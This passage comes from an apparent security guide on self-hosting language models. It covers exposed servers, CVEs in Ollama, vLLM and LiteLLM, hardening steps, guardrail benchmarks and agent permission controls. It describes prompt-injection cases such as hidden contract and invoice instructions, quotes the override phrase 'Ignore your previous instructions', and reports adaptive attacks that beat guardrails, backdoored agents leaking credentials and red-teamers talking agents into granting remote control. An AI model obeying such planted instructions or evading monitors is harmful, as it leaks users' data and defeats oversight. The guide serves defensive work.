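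None of these figures is a count of companies. SentinelLABS placed 32% of its hosts on home and telecom networks and 32% with the largest cloud providers, where a rented machine may belong to a bank or a student. Scans can also mistake decoys for open servers. And a visible chat page doesn't prove that outsiders can use the model behind it. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found that fewer than 2% of API requests to reachable Open WebUI installations got a usable response.

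Rapid7's scan found evidence of intrusion on 4,209 of the servers (54.8%), where the list of models contained names that outsiders had apparently left. These names suggest that outsiders could change the server, but not that they stole anything. The figure excludes any servers where intruders deleted the evidence.

### Flaws in the software

An attacker may also exploit a flaw in the server program. Publicly catalogued flaws have a CVE number, which a company can look up to see whether its version is affected.

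In Ollama versions before 0.17.1, a malformed model file can make the server read beyond its allocated memory, according to *CVE-2026-7482 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The leaked memory may include API keys, system prompts and the conversations of current users, and the attacker can then have Ollama upload it to an outside address. The attack requires access to Ollama's API, which other machines can't reach if the server listens only on 127.0.0.1. Companies should install version 0.17.1 or later and, if other machines could reach the server before the update, replace any keys it held.

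CVE-2025-64496 is a flaw in Open WebUI that an attacker can exploit by running a malicious model server. The Direct Connections feature, which is off by default, lets users add outside models to their chat page. MITRE's *Open WebUI Affected by an External Model Server (Direct Connections) Code Injection* (2025) explains that if a user adds the attacker's server, it can run code in the user's browser, steal their login token and take over their account. By combining this flaw with another Open WebUI feature, the attacker can run code on the company's server.

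The official texts differ on which versions are affected. MITRE's description gives "0.6.224 and prior", its version field lists everything below 0.6.35, and the copy in GitLab's advisory database stops at 0.6.33. MITRE lists 0.6.35 as the fixed version, so a company should run that version or later and leave Direct Connections off unless it needs them.

Several flaws catalogued in 2026 are at least as serious.

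| Flaw | What the attacker needs | Possible effect | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, CVE-2026-22778 | To send images or video | Code runs on the server | 0.14.1 |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-22807 | Control over a model's files | Code runs when the model loads | 0.14.0 |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-41523 | A malicious model, and Python in optimised mode | Code runs on the server | 0.22.0 |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-116177 | Access to a server running Nemotron-VL | The server runs out of memory | 0.25.0 |
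| LMCache, CVE-2026-105192 | Network access to the cache server | Code runs on the server | No fix by October 7, 2026 |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | Network access to the gateway | Theft of stored keys | 1.83.7 |

NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* traces the first flaw to vLLM 0.8.3. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates it critical and lists no adequate workaround, so patching is the only good fix.

The next two flaws undermine the checks that a company makes before loading a model. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22807* describes how vLLM ran Python from a model's repository without consulting trust_remote_code, the option meant to control this. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes a case where vLLM's only protection was an assert statement, which Python skips in optimised mode. The memory flaw is milder, but an attacker needs no login to exploit it (Ferris, 2026, *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*).

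LMCache is an add-on that speeds up servers such as vLLM by storing earlier calculations. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) traces the LMCache flaw to pickle, a format that also makes some weights files dangerous. By default, only the machine running the cache server can reach it, but the project's example Kubernetes file opens it to every network.

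A flaw in the LiteLLM gateway could let an attacker without a login read the gateway's database and the credentials it manages, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-42208*. Attacks began about 36 hours after disclosure, according to ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on May 8, with a deadline of May 11 (NVD, *CVE-2026-42208*). Attackers have since targeted three more LiteLLM flaws, according to Torres's *LiteLLM LiteLLM* (2026), which summarises a November listing by the security company VulnCheck.

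NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a November breach in which an intruder ran code on one of the company's inference servers through a flaw in SGLang, a program similar to vLLM. From there, the intruder reached an internal system and downloaded account details for about 100 users. They also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 customers' agents.

NEAR AI sells private access to open models. Its servers process confidential requests in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that the machine's operator can't see into. SGLang runs inside that area, so the intruder could have watched the requests it was processing on November 8, including confidential ones. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) noted two days later that NEAR AI had not given a CVE number or the affected versions. Other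 companies running SGLang so had no version number to compare with their own.

### Hardening the server

A company can limit accidental exposure and the damage from an unknown flaw by taking these steps in order. Each step can fail unnoticed, so each needs a test.

1. Bind the server to a private address. If the harness is on the same machine, that address is 127.0.0.1. Otherwise it should be a single internal address. Add-ons such as LMCache need the same treatment. A mistake shows up in the machine's list of open ports as 0.0.0.0 or its newer equivalent, [::].

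2. Require authentication. Since Ollama has no login, *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) recommends putting remote access behind a virtual private network or a reverse proxy, a program that checks each request before passing it on. Each application should have its own key, so that the company can revoke one without stopping the others. Authentication has failed if a request without a key gets an answer, even when the chat page asks for a password.

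3. Encrypt the connections. Without encryption, anyone who can record traffic between the harness and the server can read the courier contract and copy the key. Hou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, found insecure protocols and poor encryption settings to be widespread on public deployments. The telltale sign is a server that still answers unencrypted requests.

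4. Put the server on a separate network. Only the harness or gateway and an administrator's machine should be able to connect to it, and it shouldn't be able to reach the payroll database. If an ordinary office laptop can open a connection to the model's port, the separation isn't working.

5. Deny egress by default, since the server loads its models from the internal store. A block would stop an intruder from using Ollama to upload stolen memory, or from downloading mining software. A test connection that succeeds reveals a gap. Blocked attempts in the firewall log also need investigating, because a healthy server should make few of them.

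6. Run the server in a container with few privileges. A container gives a program its own restricted view of the machine. The program should run as an ordinary user, with read-only access to the model and no passwords it doesn't need. JFrog, the company that found the LMCache flaw, says the official LMCache containers run as root, the account with full rights, which an intruder's code would then share. The list of running processes shows which account each program uses.

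7. Separate users from one another. An inference server handles many people's requests at once, and one flaw can expose them all, so the personnel department may need its own server. Shared caches are another concern. In October, a GitHub user alleged that LMCache lets strangers read cached data belonging to other customers, though the maintainers haven't confirmed it. To test the separation, an engineer can enter an invented phrase under one account and search for it under another.

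8. Keep logs for a short time, for the reasons worked out earlier, and keep keys out of them. Two NEAR AI customers had API keys exposed in logs. A search for a known test key, or for prompt text older than the limit, shows whether the rule is working.

9. Patch quickly. A company that updates on one fixed day a month waits about 15 days on average for a fix, ten times as long as attackers took to start on LiteLLM. Where there is no fix, it has to close the port or turn the feature off. The sign of failure is a running version older than the fixed one.

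*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-Infra-Guard, a free scanner that can help with the last check. It recognises more than 75 AI programs and has over 1,400 vulnerability rules. It also handles irregular version numbers that ordinary scanners misread. It separates findings it has verified from those based only on a version number, which still need checking because the vulnerable feature may be turned off.

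### Checking one server

Suppose the purchasing assistant's Ollama server has the internal address 10.20.0.5 and sits behind a reverse proxy. An engineer logs in and runs `ss -tulpn`, a Linux command that lists every port a program is listening on.

| Listening address | Program behind it | Who might connect |
|---|---|---|
| 127.0.0.1:11434 | Ollama | Programs on this machine |
| 10.20.0.5:443 | Reverse proxy | Machines on the internal network |
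| 0.0.0.0:8000 | vLLM | Anyone on any attached network |

The third line in the port list is a forgotten test server. HackingPassion describes such an address as "open to the world", but a firewall may still block it, so the engineer tries the port from an office laptop and from a machine outside the company. Only the laptop connects, which means the server was open to the whole office but not to the internet. The engineer shuts it down and lists the ports again.

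The engineer next tests authentication by requesting the proxy's list of models without a key, from the harness's machine, which the firewall allows through. The proxy should refuse with status code 401 or 403. If it returns the list, authentication has failed. A timeout is inconclusive, because the request may never have reached the proxy.

The engineer then repeats the request with a valid key, which should work, to confirm that the proxy doesn't refuse everyone. The functions that download, create and delete models need the same test without a key, using the name of a model that doesn't exist so that a failed check does no damage.

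To test whether outbound connections are blocked, the engineer opens a command line inside Ollama's container and tries to connect to an outside website, first by name and then by IP address. Both attempts should fail. The second is needed because a blocked name lookup would make the first fail even if direct connections were still open. The same two commands should succeed from a machine with internet access, which shows that the site was working.

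Finally, the engineer checks the firewall log for both blocked attempts. If they are missing, the block works but nobody would notice an intruder's attempts. A scheduled job can repeat all these tests after every change to the server.

### Models on employees' laptops

A model on a laptop is harder to secure because several of these steps depend on the company's network, and an employee may also run Ollama at home or in a hotel. The company also can't practically block all of the laptop's outbound traffic, because the employee needs the internet to work.

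Ollama's default setting protects it well from other machines, but someone may change it to let a colleague or a phone use the model. If Ollama listens on 0.0.0.0, the model is available on every network the laptop joins, unless the laptop's own firewall blocks the port. Even with the default setting, other programs on the laptop can use Ollama because it has no login.

Scans give only a hint of how often this goes wrong. SentinelLABS found that hosts on home and telecom networks stored more models than other hosts but were less often running one, which suggests that people switch these machines on and off. Some may be work laptops, but researchers can't tell from an IP address who employs the user.

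The company can put some controls on the laptop itself. Its device-management software can turn on a firewall that blocks incoming connections on every network, reset the listening address, install updates and encrypt the disk in case of theft. An employee with administrator rights can undo most of this, so the company also needs a way to find unapproved installations. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, has an add-on that makes Ollama deployments visible.

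If a company bans local models outright, some employees will probably run them in secret. A better rule is to let employees run models on their laptops, but only with files already allowed there, and to forbid sharing those models over a network. Staff who need a shared model, or who need to work with more sensitive documents, should use the company's central server, which has to be easy enough to use that they don't set up their own.

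## Open-source guardrails that screen prompts and outputs

A guardrail is software outside the model that checks prompts, outputs or actions and can block them. Companies use guardrails because a hardened server keeps strangers away from the model but doesn't stop a harmful instruction in a document that an employee asks the model to read. A self-hosting company has to choose, install and test its own guardrails.

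### Where the checks go

In the purchasing assistant, the harness can call a guardrail at five points.

| When | What the guardrail checks | What it might catch |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | The employee's question | An attempt to talk the assistant out of its instructions |
| After retrieval | Passages from company documents | A hidden sentence in the courier's contract |
| After a tool has run | The text that the tool returned | An instruction planted on a web page |
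| Before a tool runs | The call the model proposes | An email to an unknown address |
| After the model | The finished answer | Another supplier's prices |

A company that checks only the employee's question would miss the sentence in the contract, because the question is harmless. The harness can scan each document once, when it enters the index, which saves time on later requests, but the company then has to rescan the index whenever it updates the detector.

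Chat programs normally show an answer as the model produces it, so a guardrail that needs the whole answer makes the employee wait. If the guardrail checks the answer in pieces instead, the employee may see part of a forbidden answer before the guardrail flags it.

### Three ways to check a text

A small classifier is a model trained on examples labelled harmless or malicious. It gives each text a score, and the harness blocks any text above a threshold the company chooses. Classifiers with around 100 million parameters score a text in a fraction of a second. They detect attacks that resemble their training examples, so a new kind of attack may get a low score.

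Another method is to give a larger language model a written policy and ask it whether the text violates that policy. Staff can change the policy in minutes, and the model can consider the whole conversation. But this method is slower, and an attacker can also aim instructions at the judging model.

The wording of the request to the judge also matters. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tried four wordings on one Llama model. Depending on the wording, the model caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, which are instructions hidden in material a model reads. The wording that caught 93% also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

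A programmed rule is ordinary code, such as a search for strings that look like bank account numbers. It runs almost instantly and gives the same result every time, and staff can see why it blocked something. But it covers only what its author anticipated, so an attacker can get around a list of forbidden phrases by rewording.

### LlamaFirewall

LlamaFirewall, which Meta released in April 2025 and uses in its own products, combines all three methods. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a "final layer of defense" for agents. Companies can use it for free in projects with up to 700 million monthly users.

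**PromptGuard 2** is a classifier with 86 million parameters that labels text benign or malicious. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, it handles up to 512 tokens at a time, which takes 92.4 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, the A100. A smaller version takes 19.3 milliseconds but does worse in languages other than English.

A company has to scan a 10,000-token contract in 20 pieces. This takes about 1.8 seconds if the pieces are scanned one after another, though they can also be scanned in parallel. More pieces also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each harmless piece has an independent 1% chance of triggering one, the chance that a harmless contract triggers at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%.

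Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 to label text "malicious" if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, as in "Ignore your previous instructions", whether or not it would do any harm. The label may not cover a line in a contract that asks the reader to email the current price list to the courier's accounts office, although that line could do more damage. The first version of Prompt Guard had a separate label for such embedded instructions, but Meta dropped it because the category was too broad to be useful.

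In LlamaFirewall, **AlignmentCheck** uses a second language model to compare an agent's reasoning, tool calls and output with what the user asked for. LlamaFirewall stops the agent if they diverge. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives the example of a travel agent that reads a poisoned review site. If PromptGuard 2 misses the hidden instruction, AlignmentCheck can still stop the agent when it switches from planning the trip to summarising the user's chat history for an outsider.

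An injection that stays close to the user's goal would be harder to catch. If a hidden sentence changed the address on the notice letter, the assistant would still be writing the letter the employee wanted.

*Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that Meta used Llama 4 Maverick as the second model in its tests. Maverick has about 400 billion parameters, so a company whose assistant runs on a 3-billion-parameter model would need far more hardware for the auditor than for the assistant. AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks in a private Meta dataset and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless cases. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe AlignmentCheck as still experimental.

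**CodeShield** checks code that an agent writes against programmed rules. One rule flags database queries built by pasting in whatever a user typed, which lets an attacker add commands to the query. The agent has to rewrite the code until it passes. In Meta's test, 96% of the code it flagged was insecure, but it missed about a fifth of the insecure samples.

Meta also tested PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Fogel and colleagues used for their template attacks. Daniel Vaughan's *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) reports that without protection, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time and the agents completed 47.7% of their tasks. PromptGuard 2 alone cut the success rate to 7.5% with little loss of task performance. The Daily Pac's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time with AlignmentCheck alone and 1.75% with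 both tools.

With both running, the agents completed 42.7% of their tasks, five percentage points less than without them. This means they failed roughly one in ten of the tasks they would otherwise have completed. AlignmentCheck also adds delay, because a large model has to process the agent's reasoning as it works. Meta listed reducing this delay as future work.

### What independent tests found

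All of those results come from Meta. In its private test of direct jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model ignore its safety rules, PromptGuard 2 detected 97.5% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Outsiders have measured much lower detection rates.

Fomin tested PromptGuard 2 and other detectors on about 105,000 texts from 18 datasets. PromptGuard 2 caught 48.5% of the jailbreaks and 37.3% of the indirect injections, and it flagged 0.4% of the harmless texts. Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, and was proposing a different kind of detector. But a university study, *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), found that PromptGuard 2 caught 36.9% of its attacks, close to Fomin's figure for indirect injections.

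These results differ from Meta's partly because the tests counted different things as attacks. PromptGuard 2 is designed to catch explicit orders to disregard earlier instructions, and these made up only 29% of the attacks that Shire and Kim collected.

Benchmarks also tend to overstate how well detectors work when the training and test examples come from the same collections. Fomin measured this with AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless text. A detector that Fomin trained scored 0.996 on texts from datasets it had trained on, but 0.912 when Fomin excluded each test dataset from training. A detector can score well on familiar datasets by learning that texts formatted like a certain dataset are usually malicious, but that doesn't help it screen a company's own documents.

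A detector's results can therefore differ widely between tests. ProtectAI's injection detector caught 8% of Fomin's indirect injections but 86% of the attacks in Shire and Kim's main test.

Shire and Kim mainly studied false alarms. PromptGuard 2 flagged 15% of the 1,472 harmless prompts they assembled about security, system prompts and similar subjects. They also trained their own detectors. The best had an F1 score above 0.98 out of 1, where F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and TP, FP and FN are the numbers of attacks caught, false alarms and attacks missed. But that detector blocked 31% of the harmless prompts from public collections.

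Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem, because many of the false alarms had high scores. One trained version of that detector gave 32% of the harmless prompts a score of 0.9 or more, and 63% a score of 0.1 or less. These prompts were difficult by design, so an ordinary company would see fewer false alarms, but its security team might see about this many.

### NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails, a free toolkit from NVIDIA, coordinates other checks. A company can use it to screen questions for jailbreaks, search answers for personal data and check that answers agree with the retrieved documents. Developers write the rules in a small language called Colang.

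If the purchasing company doesn't want its assistant to discuss staff pay, a developer can write a few example questions about pay and a rule that the assistant must answer them with a fixed sentence. When an employee asks something, the toolkit looks for similar examples and, in a typical set-up, uses a language model to classify the question. The rule runs the same way every time it is triggered, but triggering it depends on the model's classification, so an oddly worded question about pay may not set it off.

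NVIDIA advertises that its NeMo Guardrails toolkit makes compliance with a company's policies up to 1.4 times better while adding about half a second of delay. These figures come from NVIDIA's own test, which ran five guardrails together. Another company's results will depend mostly on the detectors and rules it adds to the toolkit. Pallakonda and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which neither NeMo Guardrails nor LLM Guard, another open-source toolkit, stopped a backdoored agent from sending out user data disguised as a search.

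### Classifiers for harmful content

Another group of open models checks for harmful content, such as threats or instructions for violence. A company might need one if customers or the public can use its assistant.

Llama Guard compares a prompt or answer with a standard list of 14 hazard categories and returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation, *Llama Guard*. The list is part of the prompt the model receives, so a company whose policy differs from it can write in its own categories. The company should test those categories before using them, because Meta trained the model on the standard ones.

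Shieldstral, which Mistral released in August 2026 as a member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, takes the policy as a question. A company might ask, "Does this text reveal what we pay a supplier?" The model computes one score for "yes" and one for "no", and the harness converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If z_yes is 2 and z_no is 0, the score is 0.88. The company can block anything above 0.5, or set a higher threshold to reduce false alarms. Each question needs its own pass through the model. To teach Shieldstral fine distinctions, Mistral used a language model to rewrite safe texts so that each broke one policy but not a very similar one (Mistral, *Introducing Shieldstral*, 2026).

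Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and fits on a graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. Mistral offers no API for it, so every user has to host it. The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, from Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0*.

| Classifier | What it checks | Licence | English prompts | Prompts in 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral, 3B | Text and images, against a yes/no question | Apache 2.0 | 88.1 | 84.6 |
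| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | Text, against a written policy | Apache 2.0 | 87.3 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | Text, against fixed categories | Apache 2.0 | 88.2 | 84.3 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | Text and images, against a list of categories in the prompt | Llama 4 Community License | 74.3 | 62.1 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | Text, against a few harm policies | Gemma terms of use | 46.0 | 33.8 |

The first three scores are too close to rank the models, and the figures come from Mistral, which makes one of them. On another multilingual test in the same set, Shieldstral scored 70.3, well below the 86.1 for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety. None of Mistral's benchmarks measures prompt injection, so a high score is little evidence that Shieldstral would detect the hidden sentence in the contract. In Fomin's test, Llama Guard caught 97.4% of openly harmful requests but only 27.4% of indirect injections,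 so a company worried about both needs two kinds of detector.

Errors in benchmarks can be as large as the differences between classifiers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a classifier with 0.8 billion parameters that missed 9.5% of the unsafe texts in an English benchmark. After the classifier's makers removed noise from the benchmark, it missed 3.1%.

### Attackers who adapt

Fomin, and Shire and Kim, used fixed collections of attacks. A real attacker can see what gets through and try again.

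*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an AI system that wrote injections, analysed the responses and revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. In more than 20,000 attacks, the attacker eventually beat every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defence that held used ordinary application code to check each response before it reached the user, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

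That is good evidence for checking outputs with programmed rules when a program can recognise the data. Code can look for a known password in an answer, but it can't list every sentence that would reveal how much the company is willing to pay a courier. Checking replies also doesn't catch a secret sent through a tool call.

Published detectors have mostly done badly against such attackers. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. In one, adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight defences tested. In the other, attacks on a set of twelve defences had success rates above 90%. *SelfGrader* (2026), which proposes a competing detector, reports that 93% of the prompts from an automated jailbreak method got past Prompt Guard. Meta warns on Prompt Guard's model card that attackers may develop ways to get past it.

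Makers of newer guardrails say theirs resist attacks better. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that its detection rate rose when an attacker repeatedly swapped in synonyms. But the attacker was trying to evade only one component, a search for similar known attacks, and the new wording may have made the prompts easier for another component to catch. The test would be harder if the attacker saw the whole system's verdict after each attempt.

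### Other languages

The purchasing company may have suppliers who write in Polish or Swahili. Meta has tested PromptGuard 2 in eight languages, and Shire and Kim's study covered only English.

Harmful-content classifiers often do worse outside English. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) compared them on policies written for African languages, and every family of models scored highest in English. The paper calls English results "a deceptive ceiling". In Mistral's table, Llama Guard 4 scored 12 points lower on the multilingual test than on the English one, while the top three each scored about four points lower. The two tests use different prompts, so language may not explain the whole difference.

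A classifier can also raise more false alarms if much of the foreign-language text in its training data was unsafe, because it may learn that text in a non-Latin script is more likely to be unsafe. HaloGuard's multilingual examples are designed to prevent this.

The largest models' own refusals seem to vary less by language than they used to. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older test with 13 recent models. For those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe answers in languages with little training data was within one percentage point of the rate in widely used ones. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), 22 of 61 configurations of closed models were more vulnerable in English than in other languages. Neither result is strong evidence about small open-weight classifiers, which have learned far less about most languages.

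### Agent tasks

A guardrail that checks one message at a time may miss a harmful task made up of steps that are harmless on their own. For example, a purchasing assistant's job may include opening a price list and emailing a courier, but emailing the price list to the courier is a leak. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) makes this point about tool-using agents in general and describes how researchers have begun to train guard models on complete records of an agent's actions.

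Older classifiers can't easily read an agent's full record. ShieldGemma accepts at most 8,192 tokens, and the average agent request on OpenRouter is more than ten times as long. *AgentDoG* (2026) compared guard models on full records but had to feed ShieldGemma one turn at a time because its input overflowed. PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard can't take in the description of an agent's tools, so Fomin had to leave them out of one test of attacks on agents.

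### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. If the company handles 100,000 requests a day and 100 of them are attacks, the filter raises 90 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. It also misses 10 attacks.

In general, if a share *b* of requests are attacks, the filter catches a share *r* of them and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

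share of alarms that are real = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

Because b is so small, f matters much more than r.

| Filter | True alarms | False alarms | Missed attacks | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 90 | 999 | 10 | 8% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 99 | 999 | 1 | 9% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 10 | 47% |
| Catches 37.3%, wrongly flags 0.4% | 37 | 400 | 63 | 9% |

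The last row uses the rates that Fomin measured for PromptGuard 2 on indirect injections and harmless text.

Reviewing 1,089 alarms at two minutes each takes 36 hours, which would occupy four or five people every day. A company that can't afford those reviewers has to let the filter block requests on its own, including about 1,000 harmless ones a day. Employees who are blocked often will look for another tool.

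Ten missed attacks is also a low estimate if attackers can retry. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries seven times has a 52% chance of getting through at least once.

### Adding a second filter

A company that uses two filters can block a request if either one flags it, which reduces missed attacks, or only if both do, which reduces false alarms. Suppose both filters have the rates in the first row of the table and make their mistakes independently.

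| Rule | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 90 | 10 | 999 |
| Block if either flags | 99 | 1 | 1,988 |
| Block if both flag | 81 | 19 | 10 |

Different filters often make the same mistakes because their makers train them on the same public datasets. Suppose one filter catches 90 of 100 attacks, and a company adds a second that also catches 90% of attacks. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would catch about 99. If the second filter misses eight of the ten attacks that the first missed, they catch only 92, and the company still gets extra false alarms.

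Filters can share false alarms even when they work differently. Shire and Kim wrote simple keyword rules that caught only 3.5% of the attacks in their main test but flagged 23% of the harmless security prompts, many of which use the same words as attacks. Trained detectors also had trouble with those prompts, so requiring both kinds of filter to agree would remove fewer false alarms than the table suggests.

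A rough check using Meta's AgentDojo results suggests that PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck miss some of the same attacks. Of the attacks that succeeded without guardrails, PromptGuard 2 alone missed 43% and AlignmentCheck alone missed 16%. If their misses were independent, the two together would miss about 7%, for an overall attack success rate of 1.2%. Meta measured a slightly higher rate, 1.75%.

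*Beyond Pattern Matching* recommends adding a detector that uses different evidence rather than improving the existing one. Pallakonda and colleagues' tool-call monitor works this way, pairing a classifier that examines only the call with a language model that checks whether the user's request justified it. Adding the language model cut false alarms from 16.35% to 1.73%, but raised the average delay from 4 to 520 milliseconds because the classifier forwarded 43% of calls to it.

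One alternative judge, a closed OpenAI model, lowered the false alarm rate to 0.67%, but a company using it would send its tool calls and some of the conversation to an outside provider. A company that self-hosts to keep its data in-house has to host its guardrails too, with the same file checks and patching as the main model.

### One layer or false confidence

Even a weak filter has some value. *Prompt Guard 86M*, Meta's model card for the first version of PromptGuard, argues that less motivated attackers fall back on well-known phrases, which are easy to detect. An attack also has to get past both the filter and the model, and wording that gets past one may not get past the other. An alarm can be useful even when the attack would have failed, because the company can use it to identify which supplier's file to examine. PromptGuard 2 takes a tenth of a second to check each piece of text.

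Critics worry that companies will drop other safeguards once they have a filter. Suppose a manager used to approve every email the assistant sent, but the company ends that review because its new filter catches 90% of attacks. If there are 100 attacks a day, ten still reach the assistant, and any that the model follows will succeed because nobody checks its emails. The filter's reports count only the requests it blocked, so they leave out those ten. A total of 1,000 blocked requests a day would look like strong protection, even though only 90 were attacks and the rest were harmless.

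Evidence from adaptive attacks supports critics of guardrails, and Meta's *Llama Protections* also says that no single guardrail prevents every risk. Guardrails are still worth running, but a company should use permission controls to limit what the assistant can read and do, and set those limits as if there were no guardrails.

### What to measure

A company can first run the filter for two weeks without blocking anything. The harness records each alarm, and staff read a random sample of 200. If 16 are attacks, about 8% of alarms are real. The company should break down false alarms by department, language and type of document, because an average can hide a group for whom the filter would make the assistant useless.

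Legal documents need particular care in a purchasing department. One of Shire and Kim's simpler detectors wrongly flagged 25% of harmless legal texts but no harmless medical ones. Format can also cause false alarms. When they wrapped harmless security prompts in the structured text that tools return, or added other text around them, their best detector flagged 81%.

The trial can't reveal missed attacks, because they set off no alarm. To estimate how many the filter misses, the company has to plant test attacks in contracts, emails and tool results. If the filter catches 270 of 300, its detection rate on attacks like these is probably between 86% and 93%. Some of the testers should learn which attempts the filter blocked and revise them, as a persistent attacker would. The company should report the filter's detection rate against these testers separately, since it will usually be much lower.

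*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring three things besides missed attacks: how many tasks the agent completes compared with an unprotected one, how often it asks a person for approval, and how much delay the defence adds. Frequent approval requests are a security problem because people who see fifty a day stop reading them. The delay on the slowest 5% of requests is more informative than the average delay, since long documents need many passes through the filter.

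The company should also switch the guardrail off during a test and send a request to see whether the harness still processes it. Some harnesses skip the check when a guardrail crashes or takes too long, and an attacker could exploit this by sending enough text to overload the guardrail. If an assistant can send email or change records, the harness should refuse the request until the guardrail is working again.

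## Limiting what an AI agent can reach

Unlike guardrails, permission controls can stop an attack without recognising it. They set in advance which files, programs, services and addresses an agent can use, and refuse every other request.

Suppose the purchasing company also runs an accounts agent that reads each invoice, compares it with the supplier's record, enters it in the ledger and emails the supplier if a detail is missing. One invoice contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to email the complete supplier list, with bank details, to an outside "audit" address.

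### Why the limits hold when the model is deceived

The model can only propose an email, which the harness then sends. If the harness first checks the recipient against a list of permitted addresses, it will block email to any other address, whether the model is working properly, has followed a hidden instruction or contains a backdoor.

An attacker who fully controls the model can choose which of the actions permitted by the rules the agent takes, and in what order, but can't add new ones. The damage is therefore at most that of the worst sequence of permitted actions. For example, Pallakonda and colleagues' date-triggered agents sent credentials to an outside address on almost every triggered request. An egress rule that didn't permit that address would have blocked all of these transmissions, even if nobody knew the trigger.

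This only works if the model can't change the rules or use persuasion to get around them. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of attacks on agents by the company's own testers. Two common defences regularly failed: telling the agent in its prompt to avoid risky behaviour, and having a second model review its commands. The testers often succeeded by saying they were "debugging", and one agent wrote and ran a program that gave them remote control of its machine. Strict limits on outbound network connections forced them to work through the agent's chat, which was slower and less reliable. NVIDIA gives no success rates, and it makes one of the sandboxes it recommends.

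Permissions cannot stop an agent from doing harm with access that the company has granted it. In NVIDIA's tests, egress controls kept secrets from leaving over the network, but the testers got several agents to reveal them in the chat. If an accounts agent is allowed to edit suppliers' bank details, a hidden instruction can make it enter an attacker's account number. The company can remove that permission, narrow it or have a person approve each change.

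### Identity

Before a service can apply a rule to the accounts agent, it has to verify that the request comes from that agent. SPIFFE is a standard for naming programs and proving their identities, and SPIRE is open-source software that implements it. Each name looks like a web address, such as `spiffe://company.example/finance/accounts-agent`.

A central SPIRE server holds the signing key, and a helper program runs on each machine. The helper first proves to the server which machine it is on. When the accounts agent starts, it requests a certificate from the helper. The helper checks facts that the model can't alter, such as the agent's user account or container image, and compares them with the company's register. If they match, the agent gets a certificate that normally expires within an hour. The agent presents this to the supplier database instead of a password, so an attacker has no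 long-lived password to extract.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which also hosts Kubernetes, gave SPIFFE and SPIRE its highest maturity rating in 2022. Their use for AI agents is newer. Campus Technology's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) describes how HPE, which contributes to both projects, is extending this kind of identity from cloud programs to agents.

A certificate identifies a program but not the employee using it. If fifty people share one agent, the database receives the same name for all of them. NVIDIA's testers found agents that held one employee's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network. The harness therefore also has to pass on the employee's identity, and the service should allow a request only if both the agent and the employee have permission. The login company Okta is developing examples of how to do this for agents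 in NVIDIA's sandbox, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

### Authorisation rules

Cedar, a language that Amazon released as open source in 2023, lets a company write permissions as short rules that a program evaluates. Amazon uses it in production in a commercial authorisation service.

A rule for the accounts agent might be: "The agent may email a supplier if the supplier's address on file is the only recipient and nothing is attached." In Cedar, this becomes:

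```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"accounts",
  action == Action::"sendEmail",
  resource is Supplier
)
when {
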